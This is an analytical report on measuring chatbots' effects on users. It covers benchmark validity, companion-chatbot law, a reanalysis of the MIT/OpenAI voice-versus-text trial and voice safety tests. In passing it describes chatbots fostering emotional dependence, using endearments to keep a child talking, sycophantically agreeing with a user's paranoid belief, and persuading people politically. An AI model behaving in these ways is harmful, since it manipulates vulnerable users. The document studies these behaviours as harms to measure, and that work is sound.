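Bean and colleagues, a team of 29 experts, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, all published at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly half of the benchmarks were presented without evidence of validity, so journals and conferences would have rejected them if they had required it.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. That standard was lenient, since a paper could meet it by arguing that its tasks resembled real programming work. Of the papers, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Of the definitions the papers gave, 47.8% were contested.

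All these papers had passed peer review, so publication alone is weak evidence that a metric is valid. However, the review mostly covered tests of what models can do, such as reasoning and writing code, and it left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524), so the percentages are approximate.

Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations with a checklist, and want benchmark designers to publish their answers and explain any item they skip. They don't propose excluding every benchmark that doesn't meet the recommendations. With the answers published, a reader could see when a metric has no evidence yet, which is often hard to discover now.

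*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed method, evidence-centred benchmark design, adapted from educational testing. Designers first state which models they want to test, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them. They then work through five groups of decisions. The table shows these decisions for a metric that measures endearments.

| Decision | What the designer would have to justify |
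|---|---|
| What to measure | Whether the construct is the use of endearments or emotional dependence |
| Test content | Why these conversations give a chatbot a fair chance to use or avoid them |
| Test conditions | Whether to test the bare model or a companion app with its usual instructions |
| Selection of tests | Whether six conversations are enough to score a model |
| Scoring | Whether the judge recognizes endearments, and whether one should count as much as 20 |

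The designer describes each choice, gives a reason for it, and supports that reason with evidence. The evidence can be theoretical or empirical, so not every choice needs a trial. A psychological theory might support the choice of construct, whereas an experiment comparing the judge with human raters would better support the scoring.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three well-known benchmarks and found that the designers had rarely gathered evidence for their choices. One benchmark, HELM, measured social bias partly by counting words associated with different groups, such as the surnames "gomez" and "martinez". Its designers described these word lists clearly but gave little reason for choosing those groups or for treating equal counts as unbiased.

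Liu and colleagues concede that their method could be slow and expensive enough to discourage people from making benchmarks, and that designers might treat it as a formality. These risks matter for projects like ImpactBench, whose organizers want contributions from clinicians and teachers who have never built a benchmark.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that operate companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not define "evidence-based".

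Several methods could qualify. Psychiatrists have had tested questionnaires on suicidal thoughts since the 1970s, but those require asking the patient questions, and a chatbot company usually has only what the user happens to write. The company could instead use a classifier that agrees with clinicians' readings of chats, or look for one that predicts later suicide attempts. These methods need very different evidence, and the law doesn't indicate which would be enough.

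From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. The report must contain only the listed items, which don't include error rates. A high number of referrals could therefore mean that a company has many users in distress, a sensitive detector or a lot of false alarms.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill had stronger checks, requiring companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to submit to regular independent audits. The version the governor signed in October 2025 has none of these requirements. It does let people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so courts may have to decide what "evidence-based" means.

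The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) gives much more detail about evidence. The code is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks under the code's safety chapter, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) calls the definition too vague to cover the risks to elections and civic participation. It also seems to fit poorly with a companion chatbot that gradually makes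 individual users dependent, although the code separately mentions public mental health among the risks companies should consider.

Evaluations under the code must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company could demonstrate internal validity with large enough samples, repeated runs and figures for agreement between human raters. Peer review is one way to demonstrate reproducibility, but the company could instead give its data and computer code securely to the EU's AI Office, so the evidence does not always have to be public.

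External validity means that the results can represent "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company could meet this standard by showing that its model manipulates people as rarely in real use as in tests. It wouldn't have to show how often the manipulation works, even though the code defines the risk by the effect on people's behaviour and beliefs. A trial with human participants would fit the code's requirements, but it isn't needed to meet the standard for external validity.

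### One metric at five levels of evidence

How much evidence a metric needs depends on what people do with its scores. Liu and colleagues use a definition of validity from educational testing that refers to the "proposed uses of tests". An exam might be good enough to show a teacher which topics to review but not to decide who gets into university. The same reasoning can apply to ImpactBench's metric for pet names and other endearments.

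The weakest support for a metric would be expert opinion. A psychologist might reasonably suspect that a chatbot calling users "sweetheart" encourages lonely people to treat it as a partner. That is enough reason for researchers to start counting endearments, though they would still need a definition that excludes "Dear Ms Ahmed" at the top of a draft letter.

Research on human relationships would help, but its findings are mixed. Carol Bruess and Judy Pearson found in 1993 that happier married couples reported using more private expressions, including pet names. Kristine Williams and colleagues found in 2009 that nursing home residents with dementia were more likely to resist care when staff used "elderspeak", babyish speech that includes words like "honey". Chatbot users might react in either way, or in neither. A chatbot can use a pet name in its first message, without the years together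 that a pet name between spouses usually reflects.

Records of chatbot use could show whether people whose chatbots use endearments are more dependent on them. Phang and colleagues already have a classifier that detects endearments. But a dependent user may have asked the chatbot to talk that way, in which case the dependence came first.

A randomized trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would give people two versions of the same chatbot that differed only in whether they used endearments, then measure emotional dependence after a month. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking models can't isolate the effect of endearments, because it varied many signs of closeness at once.

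Even a good trial's results might not apply to other people or models. In parts of northern England, strangers call each other "love", so the word may have little effect there. Several trials with users of different ages and languages, and with different chatbots, would show how far the result holds. The table gives one reasonable way to match the evidence to its uses, assuming that each new study supports the suspicion of harm.

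| Strongest evidence so far | Research | Public ranking | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Start counting endearments | Report the count without calling it harmful | None |
| Studies of human relationships | Plan studies with chatbots | Report the count as a possible concern | None |
| Correlation in chatbot use | Test whether endearments cause dependence | Report the count as a possible risk | At most, a duty to monitor |
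| One good trial | Repeat it with other people and models | Rank similar chatbots by risk to similar users | A duty to warn or to test further |
| Several consistent trials | Study who is most at risk | Rank chatbots by this risk more generally | Limits on endearments, with penalties |

If a trial large enough to detect a small effect of endearments on dependence found none, ImpactBench should stop treating endearments as a failure. If it found that endearments reduced dependence, ImpactBench should reverse the metric's label.

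The table's evidence requirements would be too strict for more serious behaviour. A legislature needn't wait for several trials before banning chatbots from encouraging suicide, because the possible harm is enormous and users would lose nothing of value. It could also ban behaviour it considers wrong in itself, such as a chatbot calling a child "darling" to keep them talking. Such a law wouldn't require evidence that the child became dependent, but enforcing it would still require a reliable way to detect the behaviour. ImpactBench's judge is good enough for research, but its verdict on the same conversation sometimes changes between runs, so it would be a poor basis for a fine.

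## The trial that compared text with voice, and its two analyses

MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial, partly to find out whether speaking to a chatbot affects people differently from typing to one. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice had some advantages over text. In a later version of the paper, they reported no significant effect of either voice or text. Both versions describe the same 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, so the new conclusion must come from the analysis or from how the researchers interpreted it.

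### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type to ChatGPT, speak to a version with a neutral voice, or speak to a version with a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each participant one of three conversation types. People assigned personal or non-personal conversations received a set topic each day, while those assigned open-ended conversations could talk about anything. Together, these assignments produced nine conditions.

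Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they each exchanged roughly 11 messages a day with it. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, with questionnaires that mostly predate chatbots. According to MIT Media Lab, the team registered its plans in advance and designed the trial to identify the causal effects of modality and type of use.

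The assigned topics changed what people talked about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second paper from the trial, classified 43.1% of conversations in the personal condition as emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended condition and close to zero in the non-personal one.

### What the first version reported

The March 2025 version found benefits of voice after statistically adjusting for how many minutes a day people used the chatbot. According to Phang and colleagues' summary, people in both voice groups were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. With longer daily use, the advantage lost statistical significance. People who had high dependence or problematic use at the first measurement also improved more with the engaging voice than with text.

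The topic of conversation also seemed to matter. The MIT Media Lab reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users, though personal conversations might seem more likely to do so.

The effects were small. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) examined the first version's results on conversation topics in their published critique, *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. The strongest interaction had a coefficient of 0.05, for the link between non-personal topics and contact with other people. They equate this with a correlation of about 0.05, which would account for 0.25% of the variation between people.

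The loneliness score is the average of eight answers, so raising one answer by one step raises a person's score by 0.125. If two in five people did this, the group's average would rise by 0.05. The scales for contact with people and emotional dependence are wider, so a difference of 0.05 is an even smaller part of their range.

The first version also contained a result that conflicted with its headline finding. Besides the regressions that held use constant, Fang and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to people's week-by-week answers, accounting for the similarity between answers from the same person. Voice had no significant effect in that model.

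### The problem with holding use constant

People who spoke to the chatbot used it for longer. Average daily use was 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Because the modality affected how long people used the chatbot, comparing only people with equal use can create a difference between voice and text where none exists. That comparison may still seem fairer, since without it a difference could come from the extra minutes.

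In a hypothetical trial, 100 people type to a chatbot and 100 speak to it. Everyone starts with a loneliness score of 2.3. Half of each group have a good month and become less lonely, and the other half have a bad month and become lonelier. The chatbot doesn't affect anyone's loneliness, but people having a bad month use it for two more minutes a day. Speaking instead of typing adds another two minutes a day.

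| | Minutes a day, text | Minutes a day, voice | Final loneliness, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good month (50 people per group) | 3 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Bad month (50 people per group) | 5 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 2.3 |

The text and voice groups end with the same average loneliness, as they should. But among people who used the chatbot for five minutes a day, text users score 2.6 and voice users 2.0. Voice appears to reduce loneliness by 0.6 points because this comparison matches text users who had a bad month with voice users who had a good one.

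A regression on these 200 people would make the same mistake. It would estimate that voice lowers loneliness by 0.6 points and that each extra minute raises it by 0.3, although neither has any effect. In a simple regression like this one, the two comparisons are related as follows:

difference with use held constant = plain difference − (change in outcome per minute × extra minutes)

Here that is 0 − (0.3 × 2), or −0.6. Adjusting for people's first loneliness score would not help, because everyone started at 2.3.

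In the real trial, people who used the engaging voice averaged 1.81 more minutes a day than people who used text. If each extra minute were associated with 0.02 more points of loneliness (an invented figure), controlling for minutes of use would make the engaging voice look almost 0.04 points better than a comparison without that control. That difference is tiny, but so were the effects that Ophir and colleagues examined.

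The finding that the advantage fades with heavy use has the same weakness. A person who types to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day may be more unusual than one who speaks to it for that long, so the differences between text and voice users can change with the level of use.

If nothing else affected both use and loneliness, holding use constant would show what voice does apart from encouraging longer conversations. A company deciding whether to offer voice would also need the comparison without that adjustment. If voice makes people talk for longer, and this makes them lonelier, that loneliness is part of the effect of offering voice.

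The minutes are also uncertain because Fang and colleagues had to estimate how long people spent typing. Some of the gap between text and voice could come from this estimate, which may also be why the text group's average was below the required five minutes.

### What changed in the revised version

The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), states in its abstract that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", which include both the conversation types and the modalities. It adds that both people and the chatbot behaved differently across the conditions, so the assignment changed the conversations without a detectable effect on the four outcomes.

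The abstract doesn't explain what changed in the analysis. Two possible sources of the original result are holding use constant and the way the first version counted its data. The first version's regression table for voice and text lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many separate observations the regression uses. If each of the 981 participants counted once, the number should be below 981. Five weekly rows per participant would make 4,905 rows, which fits the listed figure once the number of coefficients in the regression is subtracted.

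If the regression treated those rows as independent, it greatly overstated the strength of the trial's evidence. Copying each person's final score five times adds no information, but it shrinks the standard errors by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five). A difference that appeared to be three standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant, would be only 1.3 from zero. This would also explain why the mixed-effects model, which accounts for repeated measurements, showed no effect of voice. However, this explanation is inferred from the table, and the researchers may have revised their conclusion for another reason.

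The revised conclusion is more reliable because it is the researchers' later judgement and agrees with the mixed-effects model in the first version. The earlier advantage for voice also depended on an adjustment that can create such an advantage by itself.

The original finding has continued to circulate, although the revision no longer supports the part about voice. In reporting on a later study of lonely students, 404 Media cited the March 2025 paper's finding that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". Ophir and colleagues, who criticized the paper in May 2025, rejected its claims of harm but recommended that readers focus on the fall in loneliness, "especially after interacting with an engaging voice-based chatbot".

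### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the first version, heavier users were lonelier, had less contact with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. According to the revised abstract, this pattern was consistent across the assigned conditions.

The researchers required a minimum amount of use but didn't randomly assign anyone to use the chatbot more. Heavy use could have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier could have turned to the chatbot more often. A third factor, such as losing a job, could have caused both. So OpenAI describes the associations as "not causal". MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

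Ophir and colleagues make the same objection but overstate one part of it. They imagine a participant, Jonny, whose loneliness total falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He improves a great deal but may still be lonelier than most people at the end. They argue that if he uses the chatbot heavily, a regression on final scores would link his use to high loneliness instead of to his improvement.

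But the regression also included people's first scores, which predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.877. If average loneliness stayed the same, someone who started at 32 would be expected to finish at about 30. Jonny's 22 would count as an unusually good result, and because he used the chatbot heavily, it would make the chatbot look better. Switching to change scores, as Ophir and colleagues suggest, wouldn't alter the estimate for use if the first score stayed in the regression.

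Their broader objection holds because a first score can't account for what happens later. Two people may both start at 2.5, but if one separates from a partner in the second week, that person may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. A questionnaire also measures loneliness imprecisely, so people with the same first score may not have been equally lonely at the start.

Some of the personal characteristics linked to worse outcomes are just as hard to interpret. In the revised version, people who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. Trust may lead to dependence or result from it.

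Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot for, say, five minutes or an hour a day would help separate cause from effect. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness dropped when people gave up AI assistants, which makes a harmful effect of use more plausible. But their participants mostly used AI for work, so the finding may not apply to emotional conversations.

"Heavy" use in the MIT and OpenAI trial was also light by the standards of devoted users of companion chatbots. According to Ophir and colleagues, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

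### What the comparison left out

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of using one. Two smaller trials included people who didn't use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people for 21 days, with a control group that played word games. It found no significant effect of the companion chatbot on people's social health and relationships.

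In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a supportive chatbot, text another first-year student or write a short journal entry each day for two weeks. Texting the chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting another student. A trial that compares only chatbots would miss this difference, and two chatbots could have identical effects even if both took time away from something better.

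Ophir and colleagues would have preferred the non-personal condition as the reference group for conversation topic, because people in the open-ended condition could also discuss their feelings. This is a fair point, but people in the open-ended condition discussed their feelings much less than those in the personal condition, so the open-ended group is still a useful contrast.

The comparison of voice with text had a more serious problem because the neutral and engaging voices ran on different instructions, which changed the wording of the replies as well as the sound. If the engaging voice had reduced loneliness, the researchers couldn't have told whether its tone or its wording was responsible. Participants in the voice groups could also type, which would make these groups more like the text group and any effect of speech harder to detect.

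Phang and colleagues report that nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and that participants had more experience with typing to it. Four weeks of voice use could therefore include a period of novelty or awkwardness that regular users no longer experience.

The trial lost 61% of its participants. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. Fang and colleagues also excluded people who did not keep to their assigned modality. Someone who shares a flat and dislikes talking aloud to a chatbot might be excluded from the voice group for typing, but would stay in the trial if assigned to text. The remaining groups might then differ, even though random assignment had made them alike at the start.

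### What the null result rules out

The revised result makes a large average difference between voice and text unlikely, at least for people like those who finished the trial and used the chatbot for a few minutes a day. It doesn't establish that voice and text have the same effects.

With about 327 people in each modality, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, by the usual rule of thumb. Adjusting for first scores would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.11 if those scores explained three-quarters of the variation in final scores. Combinations of voice and topic are harder to test because each of the nine conditions had only about 109 people. Without adjustment, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.38 standard deviations between two conditions.

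To support a claim that voice and text are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. Suppose they chose 0.1 points on the loneliness scale. An estimate of 0.02 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 would support equivalence, because the whole interval is within that limit. With an interval from −0.15 to 0.19, the same estimate would still be "not significant", but voice might raise or lower loneliness by more than 0.1 points.

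The average difference could also be close to zero because the engaging voice comforted some people and made others more dependent. The first version reported greater improvement among people with high initial dependence, which might be a sign of this, but the result comes from the earlier analysis and needs testing in new participants. It also concerns a small part of the sample, since most people scored near the bottom of the dependence scale.

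The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare, severe harm. Even if none of the roughly 327 people with the engaging voice had developed a serious dependence, the true rate could have been as high as 0.9% by a standard approximation, or 9,000 in every million users.

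## Whether voice needs its own measurements

The four-week trial asked people how they felt after weeks of typing or speaking. Researchers also want to score the conversations themselves, but they built most of their tools for text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. A developer with a text metric for flattery or emotional dependence has to decide whether to trust it for speech.

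One view is that spoken AI systems influence people through their words, so analyzing transcripts is enough. Another is that tone, timing and interruptions also affect people, so voice needs its own metrics. A compromise is to measure the same constructs in text and voice, but to check that each metric is valid for speech before relying on it there.

### The case for each view

Research on what makes chatbots persuasive supports using transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage over expert debaters largely to the amount of information it supplied, which a transcript preserves. In the spoken conversations about feminism, Frantzi and colleagues used the same cheerful voice for every participant, yet opinions moved in opposite directions depending on which side the model took. This shows that words matter in speech, although the voice may still have added to their effect.

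People who want separate metrics can point to research on human speakers. *Voice Persuades* (2019), which describes four experiments, found that people trying to persuade by changing how they speak tended to talk louder and vary their volume more, which made them sound confident and helped them win listeners over. A synthetic voice might not have the same effect. But if it did, a recommendation spoken confidently could be more persuasive than a hesitant one with the same transcript.

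Some possible effects of voice also have no counterpart in text. Users can interrupt a voice model whenever they like, which would be rude between people. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) raises the possibility that long use might change social norms. Measuring whether people start interrupting their friends more would require a new metric, because nobody can interrupt a typed message in the same way.

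The argument for the compromise is that many constructs don't depend on the channel. Someone who feels distressed without a chatbot is dependent on it whether they type or talk. If researchers defined dependence differently for voice, they couldn't compare how much of it each channel causes. But the signs of dependence may differ between text and voice, so a metric that detects them in one could miss them in the other.

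### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript can leave out how something was said. If a user says "I'm fine, you can go" while crying, the transcript may show only an ordinary goodbye. It also may not show whether the chatbot's "Don't go yet" was a joke or a plea. Transcription software can also get the words wrong, and transcribing "I can't cope" as "I can cope" reverses the meaning.

How much a transcript leaves out depends partly on how the system handles speech. OpenAI describes three designs that ChatGPT has used.

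| Design | How it works | What the model writing the reply receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cascaded | One model transcribes the user, another writes a reply and a third reads it aloud | Words only |
| Turn-based | One model takes in and produces sound, but waits for the user to stop | Sound, one turn at a time |
| Full-duplex | The model listens and speaks at the same time | Continuous sound |

In a cascaded system, the transcript contains all the information the middle model had about what the user had just said. A judge model that reads it can fairly assess how the chatbot responded, though not how the reply sounded to the user. In the other designs, the chatbot may respond to something that isn't in the transcript. If it comforts a user whose voice is breaking, a judge that sees only calm words might label the comfort excessive.

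Full-duplex speech creates a further problem because transcripts may omit the short sounds a chatbot makes while listening. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt, and it can say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is talking. If a man says his neighbours are spying on him, those sounds may come across as agreement. A transcript without them might contain only the chatbot's later, careful challenge, and a sycophancy metric would give it a good score.

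### Why words, messages and minutes don't compare

Researchers often count things in conversations, such as emotional statements or messages per day. These counts can change when people switch from typing to talking, even if nothing else changes.

Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared 252 interviews conducted by an AI system. Some participants spoke, some typed and some could choose. Spoken interviews contained 236% more words than typed ones and 138% more distinct words, but only 28% more themes.

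The table applies the word and theme figures to an invented typed interview with 100 words and ten themes. The assumed speeds are 40 words a minute for typing and 150 for speaking.

| | Typed | Spoken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 336 | +236% |
| Themes | 10 | 12.8 | +28% |
| Themes per 100 words | 10 | 3.8 | −62% |
| Minutes spent answering | 2.5 | 2.2 | −10% |
| Themes per minute | 4 | 5.7 | +43% |

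Speaking raises the number of themes per interview and per minute but lowers the number per 100 words. If the themes were signs of emotional dependence, a researcher could make voice look better or worse than text just by choosing what to divide by.

Valli's *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews* measured how people answer questions, not how an AI system influences them. According to a note accompanying the paper, Valli also works for Glaut, whose platform appears in the study, and so has a commercial interest in AI interviews. Not every result favors voice, though. Participants reported being about equally willing to open up in every format, and 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

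Other research suggests that longer answers contain less extra information than their length implies. *Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions* describes an experiment with US participants in which spoken answers were longer but only slightly more informative. It measured information by entropy, which is higher when words are more varied and harder to predict. Greenbook, a publication for market researchers, reports that spoken answers were about 70% longer than typed ones, but only 40% longer without repetitions and filler words. However, few respondents chose to speak, and those who did may have been more talkative to begin with.

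Message counts are also unreliable for voice. A turn-based voice model treats silence as the end of a turn, so a pause for thought or the noise of a passing lorry can split one sentence into two messages. With a full-duplex model, researchers must decide whether each "mhmm" is a message. If they count each one, a chatbot that often says "mhmm" will seem to have far more exchanges with its users than one that rarely does.

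Minutes of use are a misleading way to compare voice with text because people usually read faster than they speak. At 150 words a minute, a 300-word reply takes two minutes to hear, but many adults could read it in little more than one. The extra minutes that voice users spent with ChatGPT in the four-week trial therefore don't show that they received more content.

### Testing whether a score means the same in speech

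For a construct such as dependence, measurement equivalence between text and speech means:

expected score in text at a given true level = expected score in speech at the same true level

Researchers can't test this by comparing average scores, because voice users may really be more or less dependent than people who type. The test requires a separate judgement of each conversation.

For example, a company might train a classifier to detect emotional dependence in typed conversations, then run it on transcripts of spoken ones. To check the classifier, trained raters read 1,000 typed conversations and listen to 1,000 spoken ones. In this hypothetical example, they find signs of dependence in 100 of each.

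| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that show dependence | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 18 | 45 |
| All flagged conversations | 98 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 53% |

In speech, the classifier misses half the real cases, and nearly half its flags are wrong. Comparing flag counts would hide these errors, because the classifier flags almost the same number of conversations in speech as in text. If the company changed its voice model to reduce the number of flags, it might remove harmless behaviour and leave much of the dependence untouched.

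The researchers could find the cause by preparing three versions of each spoken conversation: the software's transcript, a corrected transcript and the recording. If the classifier does well on corrected transcripts, the problem is the transcription software. If it does badly on them while human readers do well, it probably can't handle the fillers and broken sentences of ordinary speech, and training it on spoken conversations should help. If the human readers also miss cases that listeners catch, the missing information is in the sound, and a classifier that reads only words can't recover it.

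Different raters should read and listen, because someone who has heard a user cry will remember it when reading the transcript.

This check matters for a result from the four-week trial, in which Fang and colleagues found more emotional content and self-disclosure in text conversations than in voice ones. People may have opened up more when they typed, but they may also have expressed some emotion through their voices, which a score based on words would miss.

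Whether a metric's scores must be comparable across speech and text depends on what researchers want to compare. To find out which of two voice models encourages more dependence, they only need a metric that works equally well for both models in speech. If they want to know whether the voice version of a chatbot causes more dependence than the text version, a given score must indicate the same level of dependence in speech as in text.

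Questionnaires need checking too, even when voice and text users fill in the same form on a screen. A voice user who agrees with "I would miss talking to it" may be thinking of a particular voice, while a text user may be thinking of useful advice. Researchers can test whether both groups understand the statement the same way, using the methods they use to compare translated statements across countries.

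### Whether the sound of a voice changes minds

Rechecking every metric for voice is necessary only if sound affects people. The best test is to randomly assign people to text or voice and measure persuasion, but Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence from such comparisons as sparse.

One of the studies they cite found an advantage for voice. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard voice, or a voice whose intonation took account of what the user already knew, as a speaker might by stressing a feature that is new to the listener. People who heard the adapted voice liked the brand more than those who read text, apparently because the agent seemed more human and personal.

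*Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), an earlier experiment with 450 people, suggests the opposite. Participants found a text assistant more human-like than either of two voice assistants, and this impression was associated with a better opinion of the brand and a stronger intention to buy. Voice could also take more mental effort to follow, which made people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

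Differences in the quality of the synthetic speech may explain the conflict. A flat voice could make an assistant seem less human than text does, while a natural-sounding one could make it seem more human. "Voice" isn't a single treatment, and a result from 2022 may not apply to a system that makes listening sounds while its user talks. Both experiments were also about shopping, so they provide little evidence about political opinions or emotional dependence.

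*The Sound of Persuasion*, a much larger experiment, compared voices with each other. AI agents talked to 4,300 people by phone and tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same prompt, but each was randomly assigned a male- or female-sounding voice. On average, this made no difference to how persuasive they were. However, only female-sounding agents were penalized for taking positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

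A metric based only on transcripts could miss that penalty, even if it predicted the average effect well. But the conversations were live, so agents given the same prompt could have used different words. Some people may have argued more with a female-sounding agent, which would have changed its replies. The experiment also had no text group, and other features of a voice, such as warmth or hesitation, could matter more than its apparent gender.

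*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models persuade people in both text and audio. GPT-5 tried to change participants' minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." The 24 people in the audio group changed their views significantly more than a control group that discussed an unrelated topic.

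This is reasonable evidence that a spoken chatbot can persuade, but not that voice and text are equally persuasive. The standard text group had only 32 people, so even if the researchers had assigned people to the audio and standard text groups at random, they could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is very large for this field. Participants in the audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation, so some of the effect may have come from reading. And because the system transcribed their speech, GPT-5 probably couldn't respond to their tone.

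A University of Kansas study suggests that human-like design may affect users' caution as well as their opinions. Andrew Chen's team surveyed 277 users, as KU News reports in *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it.

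The researchers didn't assign anyone to a more or less human-like assistant, so the study doesn't establish the causal link in the headline. Users who already enjoy their assistant may be more likely to describe it as human-like. Human-likeness in the study also includes appearance and personality, so the result can't be attributed to voice alone.

This evidence makes it risky to assume that a text metric will work in speech, since the same kind of recommendation had different effects depending on the voice. But it doesn't justify creating a separate voice version of every metric. A count of false claims should work in both channels if the transcripts are accurate, whereas a measure of warmth probably won't, because tone conveys so much of it. Developers with limited time could start by rechecking the metrics that depend most on tone and timing.

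### How OpenAI tests its voice models

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o was persuasive in text and in voice, but it changed the method between the two.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4o produced | Articles and chatbot conversations | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human comparison | Articles by professional writers | Audio clips and conversations with a person |
| Outcome | Opinions on political topics | Hypothetical party preference, also measured a week later |
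| Risk rating | Just inside medium | Low |

In text, GPT-4o beat the human articles in three of 12 comparisons but not overall. The voice test had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states with safe Senate races. Spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted preferences by 5.7%, compared with 8.9% for conversations with a person. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted them by 6.1%, compared with 7.8% for human clips. A week later, the effects of GPT-4o's conversations and clips were both below 1% in size, and the effect of the clips had changed direction.

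The tests can't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in text, although the ratings might suggest it. Party preference may be harder to change than an opinion on the minimum wage, and a live conversation with a person is a different standard of comparison from a written article. A fair comparison would have used the same topics, outcome and control group for speech and text.

For its other safety tests, OpenAI turned written prompts into synthetic speech, played them to GPT-4o and mostly scored the words of the replies. The model avoided unsafe replies in 99% of text tests and 100% of audio tests, and avoided needless refusals in 89% of text tests and 91% of audio tests. Safety training in text seemed to carry over to speech, at least for refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic prompts might not represent real intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.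 It also had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safeguards less reliable.

By July 2026, OpenAI had added tests designed for voice. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports results from two of them, one using recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice chats and the other using synthetic speech created to cover difficult cases. Both tests included emotional reliance as a category. The table gives the scores for GPT-Live and for the models behind the older Advanced Voice Mode, with 1 as the best possible score.

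| Emotional reliance test | Older model | GPT-Live-1 | Older mini model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' recordings | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic speech | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

On synthetic speech, both new models did much better than the old ones. On real recordings, the smaller model didn't improve and the larger one did slightly worse, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Testing only synthetic speech would have missed this difference. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and may include persistent attempts to push the model into unsafe replies.

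The drop is also notable because the choice of test cases gave GPT-Live-1 an advantage on emotional reliance. OpenAI built the test around cases in which the older models weren't yet giving ideal replies. When researchers choose cases because one model did badly on them, a different model will tend to score better even if it is no better overall.

These tests use real voices, but they may still miss the effects of sound. OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings, generated replies and graded them, but doesn't specify whether the grader heard the replies or only read them. A reply could encourage a lonely user to call a friend while sounding hurt by the suggestion, and a grader who only read it would miss the tone. The system card also gives no scores for a text model on the same conversations, so readers can't tell whether emotional reliance is a bigger problem in speech than in text.

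A filter can hold back a typed reply until it has checked the whole text. GPT-Live's safeguards check a spoken reply during the conversation and can interrupt it, but the user may already have heard the beginning. A useful voice-specific metric would be how much of a harmful reply users hear before the system stops it.

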